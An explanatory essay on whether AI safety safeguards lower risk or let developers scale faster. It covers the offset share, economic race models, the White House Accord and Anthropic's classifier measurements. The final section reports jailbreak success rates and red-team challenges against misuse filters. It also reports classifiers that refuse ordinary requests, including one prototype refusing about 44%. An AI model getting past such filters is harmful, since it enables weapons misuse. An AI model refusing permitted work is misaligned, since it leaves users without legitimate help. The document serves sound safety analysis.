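# Telling whether an AI safety improvement lowered risk or enabled faster scaling

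## What it means for a safeguard to lower risk, and for it to permit faster development

In AI safety, a safeguard is any measure that makes a given AI model less likely to cause serious harm. Examples include filters that block dangerous requests, security controls that keep thieves from copying the model, training that shapes its behavior, and monitoring of what it does in use. When a company strengthens a safeguard, it may lower the risk it imposes on everyone else. But it may also do something it would otherwise have put off, such as releasing a more powerful model, and the risk can then end up roughly where it started. The company's announcement reads much the same in either case, so an outsider has to work out what the company did afterwards.

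Suppose a company sells access to a chatbot that can answer detailed questions about biology. A filter blocks most requests for help with making a pathogen more dangerous, but some persistent users get past it. The company then builds a better filter, and only half as many get past. If the company doesn't change its release plans, half as many dangerous answers reach people. But its managers may have been holding back the next model until autumn because it is more capable in biology, and they may now decide that the same filter makes a spring release safe enough.

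### Rules that make a safeguard a permission

Since 2023 the leading developers have published rules for decisions of this kind, called frontier safety frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from an American think tank, describes the general form. If a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. The level of ability that triggers the requirement is called a capability threshold, or a "tripwire" in the primer.

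In the primer's worked example, the threshold is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one. A developer whose model can do this may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. It may store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Until it can meet both conditions, it should not deploy or even keep the model. Models below the threshold face no extra requirements, because the aim is to prepare for the danger without slowing the technology unnecessarily.

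Once the mitigations are in place, then, the developer may go ahead. OpenAI's 2024 framework made this almost automatic. According to the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI graded dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed itself to deploy only models that scored medium or below after mitigation. A safeguard that lowered a score from high to medium therefore allowed OpenAI to release a model it otherwise could not have.

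When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, it wrote that the policy could force a pause in training if safety work fell behind, and that this gave it a direct incentive to "solve the necessary safety issues as a way to unlock further scaling". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". This commitment sets a ceiling on risk, so if a safeguard upgrade (a dated change that makes safeguards stronger) leaves a company well below the ceiling, the company can let risk rise back toward it without breaking the commitment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a similar rule in law. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model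 over safety concerns* (2026), quotes his proposal to block models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

How far a safeguard permitted a release depends on how strictly the company keeps its rule. If the company would have held the model back without the safeguard, the safeguard caused the release, and the risk of that release should be counted among the safeguard's effects. If the company would have released the model anyway, the safeguard only made the release less dangerous. Oddly, this means safeguards speed up development most at companies that keep their promises. It would be unfair to hold this against the rule, because the rule may be the reason the safeguard exists. Anthropic (2026), looking back on two and a half years of the RSP, credits it with pushing the company to build better classifiers, programs that screen a model's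 inputs and outputs, which it needed to meet ASL-3, its stricter set of security and misuse safeguards. Judging the rule and the safeguard together can therefore lead to a different conclusion than judging the safeguard alone.

### Banked, spent and the offset share

A safety improvement is *banked* if its effect remains as lower total risk. It is *spent* if stronger models, earlier release or wider use consume the effect. Most improvements will be partly banked and partly spent, so it is useful to have a number for the mixture. The *offset share* is

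offset share = 1 − (actual fall in risk) ÷ (fall in risk had the developer changed nothing else).

At 0% the developer has banked the whole improvement and at 100% it has spent the whole of it. Above 100%, risk has risen.

In an invented example, a company's model causes 2 harms per million uses, and people use it 100 million times a year, resulting in 200 harms a year. A safeguard upgrade halves the rate to 1 per million. If nothing else changed, harms would fall to 100 a year. But because the company trusts the new safeguard, it opens the model to more customers, and use grows.

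| Uses per year after the upgrade | Harms per year | Fall from 200 | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 150 million | 150 | 50 | 50% |
| 200 million | 200 | 0 | 100% |
| 250 million | 250 | −50 | 150% |

At 200 million uses, the product harms as many people as it did before the safeguard, because use has doubled. Each use is still half as dangerous as before, so the company could accurately advertise the product as twice as safe.

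If the upgrade multiplies the harm rate by *r*, and use grows by a factor *g* as a result, the offset share is *r*(*g* − 1)/(1 − *r*). When a product's use is growing quickly, that growth can easily offset a modest improvement but not a large one. If a safeguard removes 10% of the harm per use (*r* = 0.9), total harm returns to its original level once use has grown by about 11%. If it removes 90% (*r* = 0.1), use would have to grow tenfold.

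The words "as a result" matter because the offset share depends on why use grew. In the example, the company widened access because of the upgrade. If use would have reached 150 million anyway, the right comparison is with the 300 harms that the old safeguard would have allowed at that level of use. The fall is then 150, which is all that the upgrade could have achieved, and the offset share is zero. An observer who sees only the growth in use cannot tell these cases apart. They would also need to know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the upgrade.

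Catastrophes are too rare to count in this way, so for them risk has to mean expected harm, the probability of the event multiplied by the damage. The offset share is calculated the same way. If an upgrade alone would have cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, but the chance is 1 in 1,250 after a stronger model is released, the offset share is 60%. Nobody can measure such probabilities this precisely, so an outsider can hope to estimate a range, or perhaps only the direction of change.

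Riskier behavior could conceivably cancel the whole benefit of an AI safety improvement. Modeling Cooperation, a group that models competition between AI developers, describes a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems with human values and every company learns of it. A few years later, the systems in use are as risky as they were before. The group attributes this to risk compensation, the tendency of people to act more dangerously once something has been made safer, and says competition makes the effect worse. It notes that with seatbelts and bicycle helmets, risk compensation usually cancels only part of the benefit. It considers an outright rise in risk possible within its model but highly unlikely in practice.

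### Four ways to spend an improvement

The company in the example used its improvement to widen access. It could also have used it to release a stronger model. The filter would still let through half as many dangerous requests, but if each answer that got through were twice as useful to an attacker, the expected harm per use would be the same as before the improvement. Counting users would not reveal this, and counting blocked requests would make it seem that risk had fallen.

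Releasing a model in spring instead of autumn puts it in use for six more months and gives people who might defend against its misuse six months less to prepare. If the release dates of later models don't change, the company has added a single half-year of risk. The loss is lasting if every later model also comes out six months earlier, because the company has then shifted its whole schedule.

The least visible way is to put less effort into other safeguards. With a better filter in place, a company may move staff off monitoring or delay a security project, and the harm rate gradually rises again with no new product for anyone to notice. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic commits to keep mitigations as described in its Risk Reports, which are recurring published assessments of catastrophic risk across its models, or to report the change. It also commits to try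 hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. These commitments cover the upkeep of safeguards but do not limit how many people use the models they protect.

### Whose risk

So far "total risk" has meant the risk from one company. Risk can also be measured per use or across the whole industry, and an improvement can look good on one measure and bad on another.

The company that grew to 200 million uses had an offset share of 100%, but the industry's harms could still have fallen. If the extra 100 million uses came from customers who left a rival whose product causes 3 harms per million, the rival now causes 300 fewer harms. The company causes as many as before, so the industry's total falls by 300. The industry's total can also rise while the company's falls. Suppose the company grew only to 150 million uses and cut its own harms by 50, but its release led the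 rival to rush out a poorly protected model that caused 80 more. The company has kept half of its improvement as lower harm, but the industry's total has risen by 30.

Anthropic now emphasizes this distinction. Its earlier policy aimed to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.4 treats the combined risk from all developers as what matters to society. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The company therefore no longer promises to unilaterally follow its own recommendations for the industry. It does promise to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk already posed by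 other developers' models.

That last comparison, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, is sound but limited, because it treats the risk from other systems as unavoidable. In the second example above, the rival's extra 80 harms resulted from its response to the company's own release. A company that counts such harms as background will understate the harm it has caused.

### Whether spending is a bad thing

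The definition of the offset share does not imply that a high value is wrong. People disagree about whether it is, and some of that disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same figure.

Using a safety improvement to develop faster defeats the purpose for people who work on safety to make catastrophe less likely. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), one of the founders of modern AI research, argues that safety efforts inside the companies do not slow the race enough because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of "making the next model easier to ship". He also holds that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable, and on that premise a company deserves no credit for holding its risk constant. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) blames competition, which he thinks pushes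 every frontier company to invest too little in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He thinks that merely holding progress at its present pace could be a win.

A safeguard that lets a company offer more medical research or better software at the same risk still benefits the public. Similarly, safer aircraft made mass air travel possible, and few people would call the additional flights a waste of the engineers' work. Anthropic's present policy allows for this reasoning, since each Risk Report must explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify the risks. The comparison with aircraft is limited, however, because passengers choose to fly, whereas a catastrophe from AI would also harm people who never used the product and had no part in weighing its benefits.

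Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offers a separate defense. He argues that a careful company among the leaders can reduce the risk from everyone's models, because others adopt the safety methods it publishes and copy its practices to compete for staff. On this view, a release that uses up a safeguard's effect may give the company influence that lowers risk elsewhere. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, makes the related argument that if each further gain in capability is worth less to a developer than the last, a more capable developer will give up more capability for safety. The post concedes that this effect is weaker in practice because advances leak from one company to another.

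Amodei grants that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that this admission largely undermines the strategy. A company that races to the frontier in order to lead on safety draws others into competing on both capabilities and safety, and Mowshowitz considers even the best current safety practice badly inadequate. Some evidence supports the influence that Amodei describes. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies now run comparable filters against biological weapons. This is evidence that safeguards spread, but it does not settle whether they spread faster than the danger grew.

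Accepting the same risk in exchange for more benefit is much easier to defend when that risk is already small. Benton reports that Evan Hubinger, his former manager at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Someone who accepts an estimate near that has reason to want the next safety improvement used to lower risk, whatever they think in general about using such improvements to speed up development.

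## When theory predicts that safeguards lead to faster development

Economists have built several small mathematical models of whether a developer will use a safety improvement to lower risk or to develop faster. The models can't forecast what a particular company will do, but they show which circumstances make a developer likely to choose faster development, and an outsider can check for some of those circumstances.

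### One developer, no rivals

The economist Philip Trammell built the simplest of these models. A single developer takes the amount of safety work, *S*, as given and chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its AI is or how widely it deploys it. The system then either causes an existential catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. The probability that it is safe is

survival = exp(−*C*/*S*),

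where exp is the exponential function, so that exp(−1) is about 37%. At *C* = 0 survival is certain. More capability lowers it and more safety work raises it. If *C* and *S* both double, survival stays the same, so twice the safety work lets the developer have twice the capability at no extra risk.

If all goes well, the developer's payoff is *C* + *k*. The model measures capability by how much the developer values it, so each extra unit of *C* adds the same amount. The constant *k* is how much better the developer considers life without the AI than death in the catastrophe, which counts as zero. For most people *k* would be positive. The expected payoff is then

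exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*).

To find the best *C*, compare what a little more capability gains with what it costs. It raises the payoff by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) per unit and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/*S*. The developer keeps going as long as the gain is larger, and stops when the two are equal, at *C* + *k* = *S*. It therefore chooses

*C* = *S* − *k*,

or builds nothing if *S* is smaller than *k*. Putting this choice back into the survival formula gives exp(−1 + *k*/*S*). When *k* is positive, this gets smaller as *S* grows. Once the developer is building at all, more safety work makes catastrophe more likely.

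Let *k* = 1, and suppose that safety work doubles from 2 to 4.

| | *S* | *C* | Survival | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.21 |
| After it, had *C* stayed the same | 4 | 1 | 78% | 1.56 |
| After it, with the *C* the developer prefers | 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.89 |

The improvement alone would have cut the risk of catastrophe from 39% to 22%, a fall of about 17 percentage points. Instead, the risk rises by about 13 points, to 53%. The offset share is 1 + 13.4/17.2, or about 178%.

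The developer more than offsets the safety improvement because *k* is positive. Doubling *S* halves the proportional loss in survival from each added unit of capability, so the developer wants *C* + *k* to double, from 2 to 4. Since *k* stays at 1, *C* has to triple. If *k* were 0, capability would grow in proportion to safety work, survival would be 37% at any level of *S*, and the offset share would be 100%. A developer with *k* = −1, who thinks life without AI is worse than the catastrophe, would offset only about 75% of the same improvement. The developer with the most to lose responds most strongly because it was holding back the most: at *S* = 2 it chose a capability of 1, while the reckless developer chose 3.

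The developer rationally accepts a lower chance of survival because the payoff if things go well has doubled, and its expected payoff is higher than if it had kept *C* at 1.

A safety upgrade is more dangerous if the developer overestimates it than if the developer judges it correctly. Suppose safety work rises only from 2 to 3, but the developer believes it has risen to 4. It again chooses *C* = 3, and survival drops to 37%. Had it known the truth, it would have chosen *C* = 2, and survival would have been 51%. Outsiders therefore have reason to compare a developer's confidence in a safeguard with independent tests of it.

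### Whether safety is the binding constraint

The 178% figure assumes that the developer always wants more capability and can get it. Suppose *C* cannot go above 1, because a stronger system would cost more than it earned, the chips for it don't exist, or the law forbids it. At *S* = 2 the developer wants a capability of 1, which the cap allows. At *S* = 4 it wants 3 but has to stay at 1, so survival rises from 61% to 78% and the whole safety improvement goes toward lowering risk. A looser cap gives a result between this one and the uncapped one.

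| Highest *C* available | *C* after the improvement | Survival (61% before) | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 78% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 69% | 53% |
| 2 | 2 | 61% | 100% |
| 3 or more | 3 | 47% | 178% |

The safeguard and the developer's preferences are the same in every row, and the rows differ only in how much further the developer could have gone. Compensation is strong only where safety is the binding constraint, meaning that the developer would release the system sooner or make it stronger if it were safer. One way to test this is to imagine that the company received a perfect safeguard tomorrow. If its plans would hardly change, most of a real improvement will go toward lowering risk, but if it would immediately do much more, the added risk may well offset a real improvement entirely.

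The same reasoning explains why early and late safety work can have opposite effects. With the cap and *k* both still at 1, the developer builds nothing at *S* = 1, so survival is certain. The probability of survival falls to 72% at *S* = 1.5 and to a low of 61% at *S* = 2, then rises to 78% at *S* = 4 and 90% at *S* = 10. The first safety work makes a dangerous technology acceptable to use, and later work makes it safer. Trammell sees the same pattern in aviation, where early safety work led to more flights and therefore more crashes, and later work made each flight much safer.

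Trammell considers the sudden switch at the cap unrealistic. Making aircraft slightly safer probably makes pilots or airlines slightly less careful, even when they have little to gain from it. He also expects compensation to be only partial most of the time, partly because developers take time to respond. Risk is lower between the arrival of a safeguard and that of the stronger model it makes possible, so anyone who measures risk during that time will see an improvement that may not last.

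A safeguard's effect on the incentive to scale also depends on which systems it protects. In the model, raising *S* from 2 to 4 increases the chance of survival by 17 points for a system with a capability of 1, and by 25 points for a system with a capability of 3. Because the safeguard helps the stronger system more, it reduces the added risk of choosing that system. A safeguard that protected only the weaker system would give the developer no reason to move up. Trammell therefore recommends, other things being equal, work that improves the safety of the system a developer was already going to deploy, but not of the one it was holding back.

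One critic of the model argued that its central condition doesn't hold in AI, because developers are not giving up much for safety. They may never do so, and may go at full speed until the technology either succeeds or kills everyone. In that case, they would have no caution to relax when safeguards improved, and safety work would lower risk as intended. If developers did become cautious, the critic thought the main danger would be the one developer who saw less risk than the rest. Much technical safety work would still be useful then, because it helps people agree on how large the risks are.

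Trammell largely accepted this as a description of the present. He had never claimed to know how large the effect is in AI, and he agreed that developers were showing little restraint. But he thought there was a good chance that this would change. If future systems offer enormous benefits and carry large risks, developers will have much more reason to hold back, and a safeguard that removes some of that reason will speed up development more.

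The two of them agree on the test but differ about the facts, so the answer can vary between companies and over time. It can also vary between two models from one company. The company may be holding back a model above a capability threshold until a safeguard is ready, and a weaker model only until its engineers finish working on it.

### How competition changes the choice

Competition with rivals gives a developer another reason to use a safety improvement for speed. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which each company trades safety against performance by choosing a point on a curve, which shows the best performance it can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough lifts the curve, so a company that keeps its performance the same becomes safer. But it can instead move along the new curve, accepting some extra risk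 for a more capable product. Competition makes this second option more tempting because extra performance wins customers or prestige from rivals.

This is how the cheap alignment technique in Modeling Cooperation's hypothetical case could leave risk unchanged. Risk can still fall because of a limit similar to Trammell's cap. Beyond some level of performance, which the group calls the performance boundary, further gains become prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety may already be there. If they are, a safety improvement lowers risk because they have no practical way to trade it for performance. Companies that care somewhat about safety operate well short of the boundary. A small improvement at these companies may not raise total safety, which starts to rise only when alignment becomes cheap enough for them to reach the boundary.

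However, the boundary can move, because safety research sometimes produces techniques that also make systems more capable. When that happens, companies at the boundary will also compensate somewhat, though probably less than companies far from it.

Modeling Cooperation thinks an outright rise in risk is unlikely because it requires two restrictive assumptions: the safety improvement works at every level of performance, and a particular formula determines who wins the competition. Trammell's model gives an offset share above 100% without a contest, but his survival formula still makes safety work effective at every level of capability. Real safeguards often fail this condition, since a filter or training method that works on one model may work badly on a much stronger one. The 178% figure is best taken as proof that backfire is possible, not as an estimate for any actual safeguard.

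*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a related contest in which developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the developers' combined performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster rise with the computing power it devotes to safety, but fall as its system becomes more capable, at a rate that depends on a number θ (theta). A high θ means a heavy "safety tax", the extra cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one.

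Suppose that safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing power and that θ is 2. A developer that doubles its spending on both then multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by about 0.71, so it becomes less safe despite doubling its safety budget. A larger safety budget is therefore weak evidence of lower risk unless one also knows how capability changed. In the model, the case for having a careful company among the leaders depends on how much more careful it is than its competitors. Subsidizing a much more safety-conscious developer typically makes the world safer, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes the world less safe.

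### When faster safety progress favors restraint

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two companies each choose a development speed from 0 to 1 and can change it at any time. Separately, a safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no risk while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both companies' profits.

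Each company's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α (alpha), and shrinks with its rival's, at a smaller rate β (beta). In the simplest case, the chance of disaster per unit of time is a constant λ (lambda) anywhere above the threshold, and the companies start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, advancing exactly as fast as the threshold, their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β) with no risk. If both race at full speed, their profits grow at the rate α − β until disaster strikes. Racing therefore raises profit growth by (1 − *g*)(α − β) but adds a risk of disaster of λ per unit of time.

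If λ is smaller than that gain, pacing cannot last, because either company would do better by breaking away. A leading company that expects its rival to race whatever happens would give up more, (1 − *g*)α in growth, by slowing to the threshold's speed. If λ is larger than this loss, the leader would still rather slow down, and a permanent race is no longer stable. For values of λ in between, either racing or pacing can last, and the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other.

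Both dividing lines contain 1 − *g*, so faster safety progress lowers them. Let α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.45. When safety moves at half the maximum speed of development, the dividing lines are at 0.5 and 1, and pacing cannot last. When it moves at 0.8 of that speed, they are at 0.2 and 0.4, and the permanent race breaks down instead. At the faster rate, a company gives up little growth by waiting for safety, so racing is no longer worth the risk. However, if risk starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, a race can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as development can.

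This seems to contradict Trammell, but much of the difference comes from the two models' assumptions about risk. Trammell's developer faces some danger at any capability above zero and makes a single choice, so it cannot wait for a later date. Fudenberg and Koh assume a region with no danger, which expands whatever the companies do. In their model, a company that waits will soon be able to advance safely, and its rival can see it waiting and respond.

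When companies pace, their capability grows at exactly the speed of the threshold, so if *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, development speeds up by the same amount. If the threshold jumps ahead once, they race until they catch up. Safeguards lead to faster development here, as in Trammell's model, but the risk was already zero and stays there. If faster safety progress also moves companies from racing to pacing, total risk falls by more than the progress alone would have achieved, and the offset share is below 0%.

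The hopeful result therefore depends on a safe region existing and on companies knowing where it ends. Capability thresholds in safety frameworks are attempts to mark that limit. If they are in the wrong place, companies that believe they are pacing may be well above the real threshold, where faster development adds risk.

It also depends on companies being able to see each other's development. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which a company keeps a new model internal for a fixed time before deployment, so its rival learns of it late. A company that secretly races during that time builds a lead of 1 − *g* for every unit of delay. If safety advances at half speed and the delay is one year, the lead is half a year of full-speed development by the time the rival notices. The rival can then start racing too, but it cannot undo the lead. When risk is moderate, pacing holds only if the delay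 is short enough. At high enough risk it holds for any delay, and at low risk it fails even with a very short one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the delay.

More transparency does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, presents an earlier model in which a company's decision to stop development is permanent. When companies are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, they push the technology further, and very slow detection can sustain a race that ends in certain disaster. But when companies have only moderate trust that their rivals are rational, somewhat faster detection can make things worse. Each company loses less by waiting until it sees the other stop, so neither stops early. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when detection is faster still.

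### The White House Accord and freedom to race

In September 2026 the leading American AI companies agreed to audit their safety work, but did not agree on how fast to develop AI. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS, describes its four layers. Each company will run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, covering dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats. An internal team will make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess them, and an independent committee of the board will receive the findings and see that the company fixes any problems.

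The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It also does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law later. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

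Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how such an agreement would affect a race between three companies. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gives a fixed share of its computing power to capability research and 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a company that advances more slowly knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake, but a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

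The stronger the race, the more safety a company demands in return for one month of delay. If a common rule slows every company equally, none loses its place, and together they would accept the month for a cut of 0.25 percentage points in cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole period. A company acting on its own demands a cut of about 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 comes from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from the company bearing only a third of the danger its speed creates, and the remaining 7.5 from the chance of losing the prize to a rival. Auditing safety work changes none of these amounts, so the accord does not slow the race in this model.

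Audits might still lead companies to put more resources into safety. Gan works out what happens if every company must use a larger share of its computing power for safety.

| Computing power for safety | Capability research when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

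Racing companies respond to the extra safety by doing more capability research, but they still keep much of the benefit. Gan also considers a case where safety research becomes 25% more productive. If capability research stayed at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, the companies raise capability research to 61%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66%. The extra capability research therefore cancels about 26% of the reduction (the offset share), and up to 34% when the productivity gain is larger.

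These figures are much lower than Trammell's 178%, and the binding-constraint test helps explain why. Competition has already pushed Gan's companies close to their top speed, so a better safeguard could speed them up only a little. Raising capability research from 50% to 95% of computing power would shorten the race only from 18 months to 14.6.

The absolute numbers deserve little weight. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. He also assumes a 50% research share for the racing companies and adjusts the value of arriving early until the model produces it. In the row with 25% for safety, capability research takes all the remaining computing power, leaving none for customers, which is possible only because the model ignores customer revenue. Real companies would probably speed up less.

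The common rule in the last column is also extreme. With 5% for safety, it cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power and stretches the race from 18 months to 69. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%, not far below the 53.6% that the largest safety share achieves with no limit on speed. Gan's results strongly support the claim that a long slowdown would reduce risk far more than audits, but the support is much weaker for a short slowdown.

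Gan also disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether voluntary restraint can work. In Gan's model, if one company alone slows to the common-rule share, its rivals cut capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. But each company in the model chooses one research share for the whole race, so none can promise to stay slow only as long as the others do. Fudenberg and Koh allow such promises, which can hold if companies detect a breach quickly. Auditors under the accord might help by revealing what companies have built internally, but Gan notes that the accord does not require anyone to publish the results.

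### What an observer should look for

A company's situation before the upgrade can show whether safety concerns were holding it back. If it was withholding a finished model on safety grounds, or had said that a release was waiting for a particular safeguard, then they were, and Trammell's model gives reason to expect compensation. A company that was short of chips, or that released each model as soon as it was ready, probably had no faster plan that the safeguard would make possible. It also helps to know whether the safeguard will work on the company's next model or only on the one already in use.

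In the safety-performance tradeoff model, when several companies are closely matched, a large safety improvement is more likely than a small one to leave some lasting reduction in risk. If every company can copy a small improvement, they may all offset it by releasing stronger products, so an observer needs to follow rivals' releases as well.

Faster releases are less worrying if safeguards have improved just as quickly, as they do for the companies that pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Checking this requires evidence about the safeguards that doesn't come from the release decision. The time between a company first using a model internally and telling outsiders about it is also worth tracking, because rivals have less reason to trust one another's restraint if it grows.

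Gan's model implies that the share of computing power used for capability research is worth tracking. A company could pass every audit under the White House Accord and increase its safety budget while also raising that share by taking computing power away from its customers. An outside auditor could report the share alongside the safety findings, but the accord has no provision for this.

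## Checking how much the safeguard improved and what it cost

These signs concern whether a developer uses a safety improvement to lower risk or to scale faster, so they are useful only if the new safeguard is better than the old one.

To measure the improvement, testers have to attack the old and new safeguards on the same model with the same effort. A newer model may refuse more harmful requests on its own, which makes the filter around it seem better than it is. Attackers will find more weaknesses in ten hours than in one, so a short test can make a poor safeguard look strong. Misuse filters are a good example because Anthropic has published detailed measurements of several versions.

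### The same model with and without a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's early versions. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of each. They trained two classifiers on these examples. One screens what the user sends, and the other screens the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

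They then used automated jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, to ask Claude 3.5 Sonnet about chemical weapons with and without the classifiers. Without the classifiers 86% of the attacks succeeded, and with them fewer than 5% did. The model and the attacks stayed the same, so the classifiers account for the whole difference. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the share refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

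A success rate means little unless you know which attacks were tested. On a sample of attacks written by people, Claude gave a harmful answer only 14% of the time without classifiers and 0.5% of the time with an earlier pair of classifiers. The 0.5% rate doesn't make the earlier pair ten times as good, because the attackers had often reworded their questions into more innocent ones. Even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only 16% of these attacks.

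The comparison should include wrongly refused requests because a company can always stop more attacks by refusing more innocent requests. A classifier scores each exchange and blocks those above a chosen threshold, so lowering the threshold blocks more of both. In the best-known result from Sharma and colleagues, people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. The 0.38-point figure comes from a later version that those people never attacked.

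The filter a company tests may also differ from the one it deploys. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past a filter on the first of eight questions. Only four got past it on all eight, after an average of 50 hours' work. Anthropic warned that the filter it was deploying used smaller classifiers and aimed to refuse fewer innocent requests, so it might be less robust.

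### More protection or lower cost

A better filter design lets a company get more protection at the same cost, or the same protection at a lower cost. Published figures can show which it chose. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four of Anthropic's filters by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

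| Filter | How it works | Computing cost (older filter = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | One classifier reads the question and another reads the answer alone | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange | One classifier reads the answer together with the question | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | A small classifier reads everything and sends about 10% to a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
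| Production | A probe reads the model's internal activity and sends about 5.5% to a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

When Anthropic replaced the older filter with the exchange filter, the vulnerability rate fell by 53% and the computation required rose by 50%. When it moved to the two-stage filter, computation fell by 81% and the vulnerability rate hardly changed, so Anthropic used this second improvement to save computation rather than to increase protection. It could have used some of the saved computation to run larger classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues had found to be more robust.

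The production filter had 42% fewer vulnerabilities per attempt than the two-stage filter and used 87% less computing. Its probe needs little computing because it does a simple calculation on numbers that the model already produces while answering. However, refusals rose from 36 to 50 per 100,000 requests, so some of the added protection may have come from refusing more of users' requests.

If a filter's only improvement is that it uses less computing power, there is no direct fall in risk for faster scaling to offset, so its offset share is undefined. The savings can still affect risk indirectly. Cunningham and colleagues write that computing demands and wrongful refusals had limited the use of the 2025 system, and a filter that needs less computing power can protect models that had no filter before. But a company can also use the freed computing power to serve more people.

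As a rough calculation, suppose the older filter added 23.7% to the compute needed for each answer, as the 2025 version did. The production filter would then add about 0.8%, and the same chips could handle about 23% more requests. Suppose also that harm per use fell as much as the vulnerability rate, to 27% of its earlier level. If the company used all the freed capacity for new customers, the extra use would offset only about 8% of the reduction in harm. With the two-stage filter in place of the exchange filter, using the savings the same way would raise total harm, because each use would be no safer than before.

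The choice of baseline can make an improvement look larger. Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold cut in compute relative to the exchange filter, which used more compute than its predecessor. The cut is about 29-fold relative to that older filter. They also compare the production filter's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, a fall of 87%. The fall is 32% relative to their own version of the older filter, which refused 0.073%.

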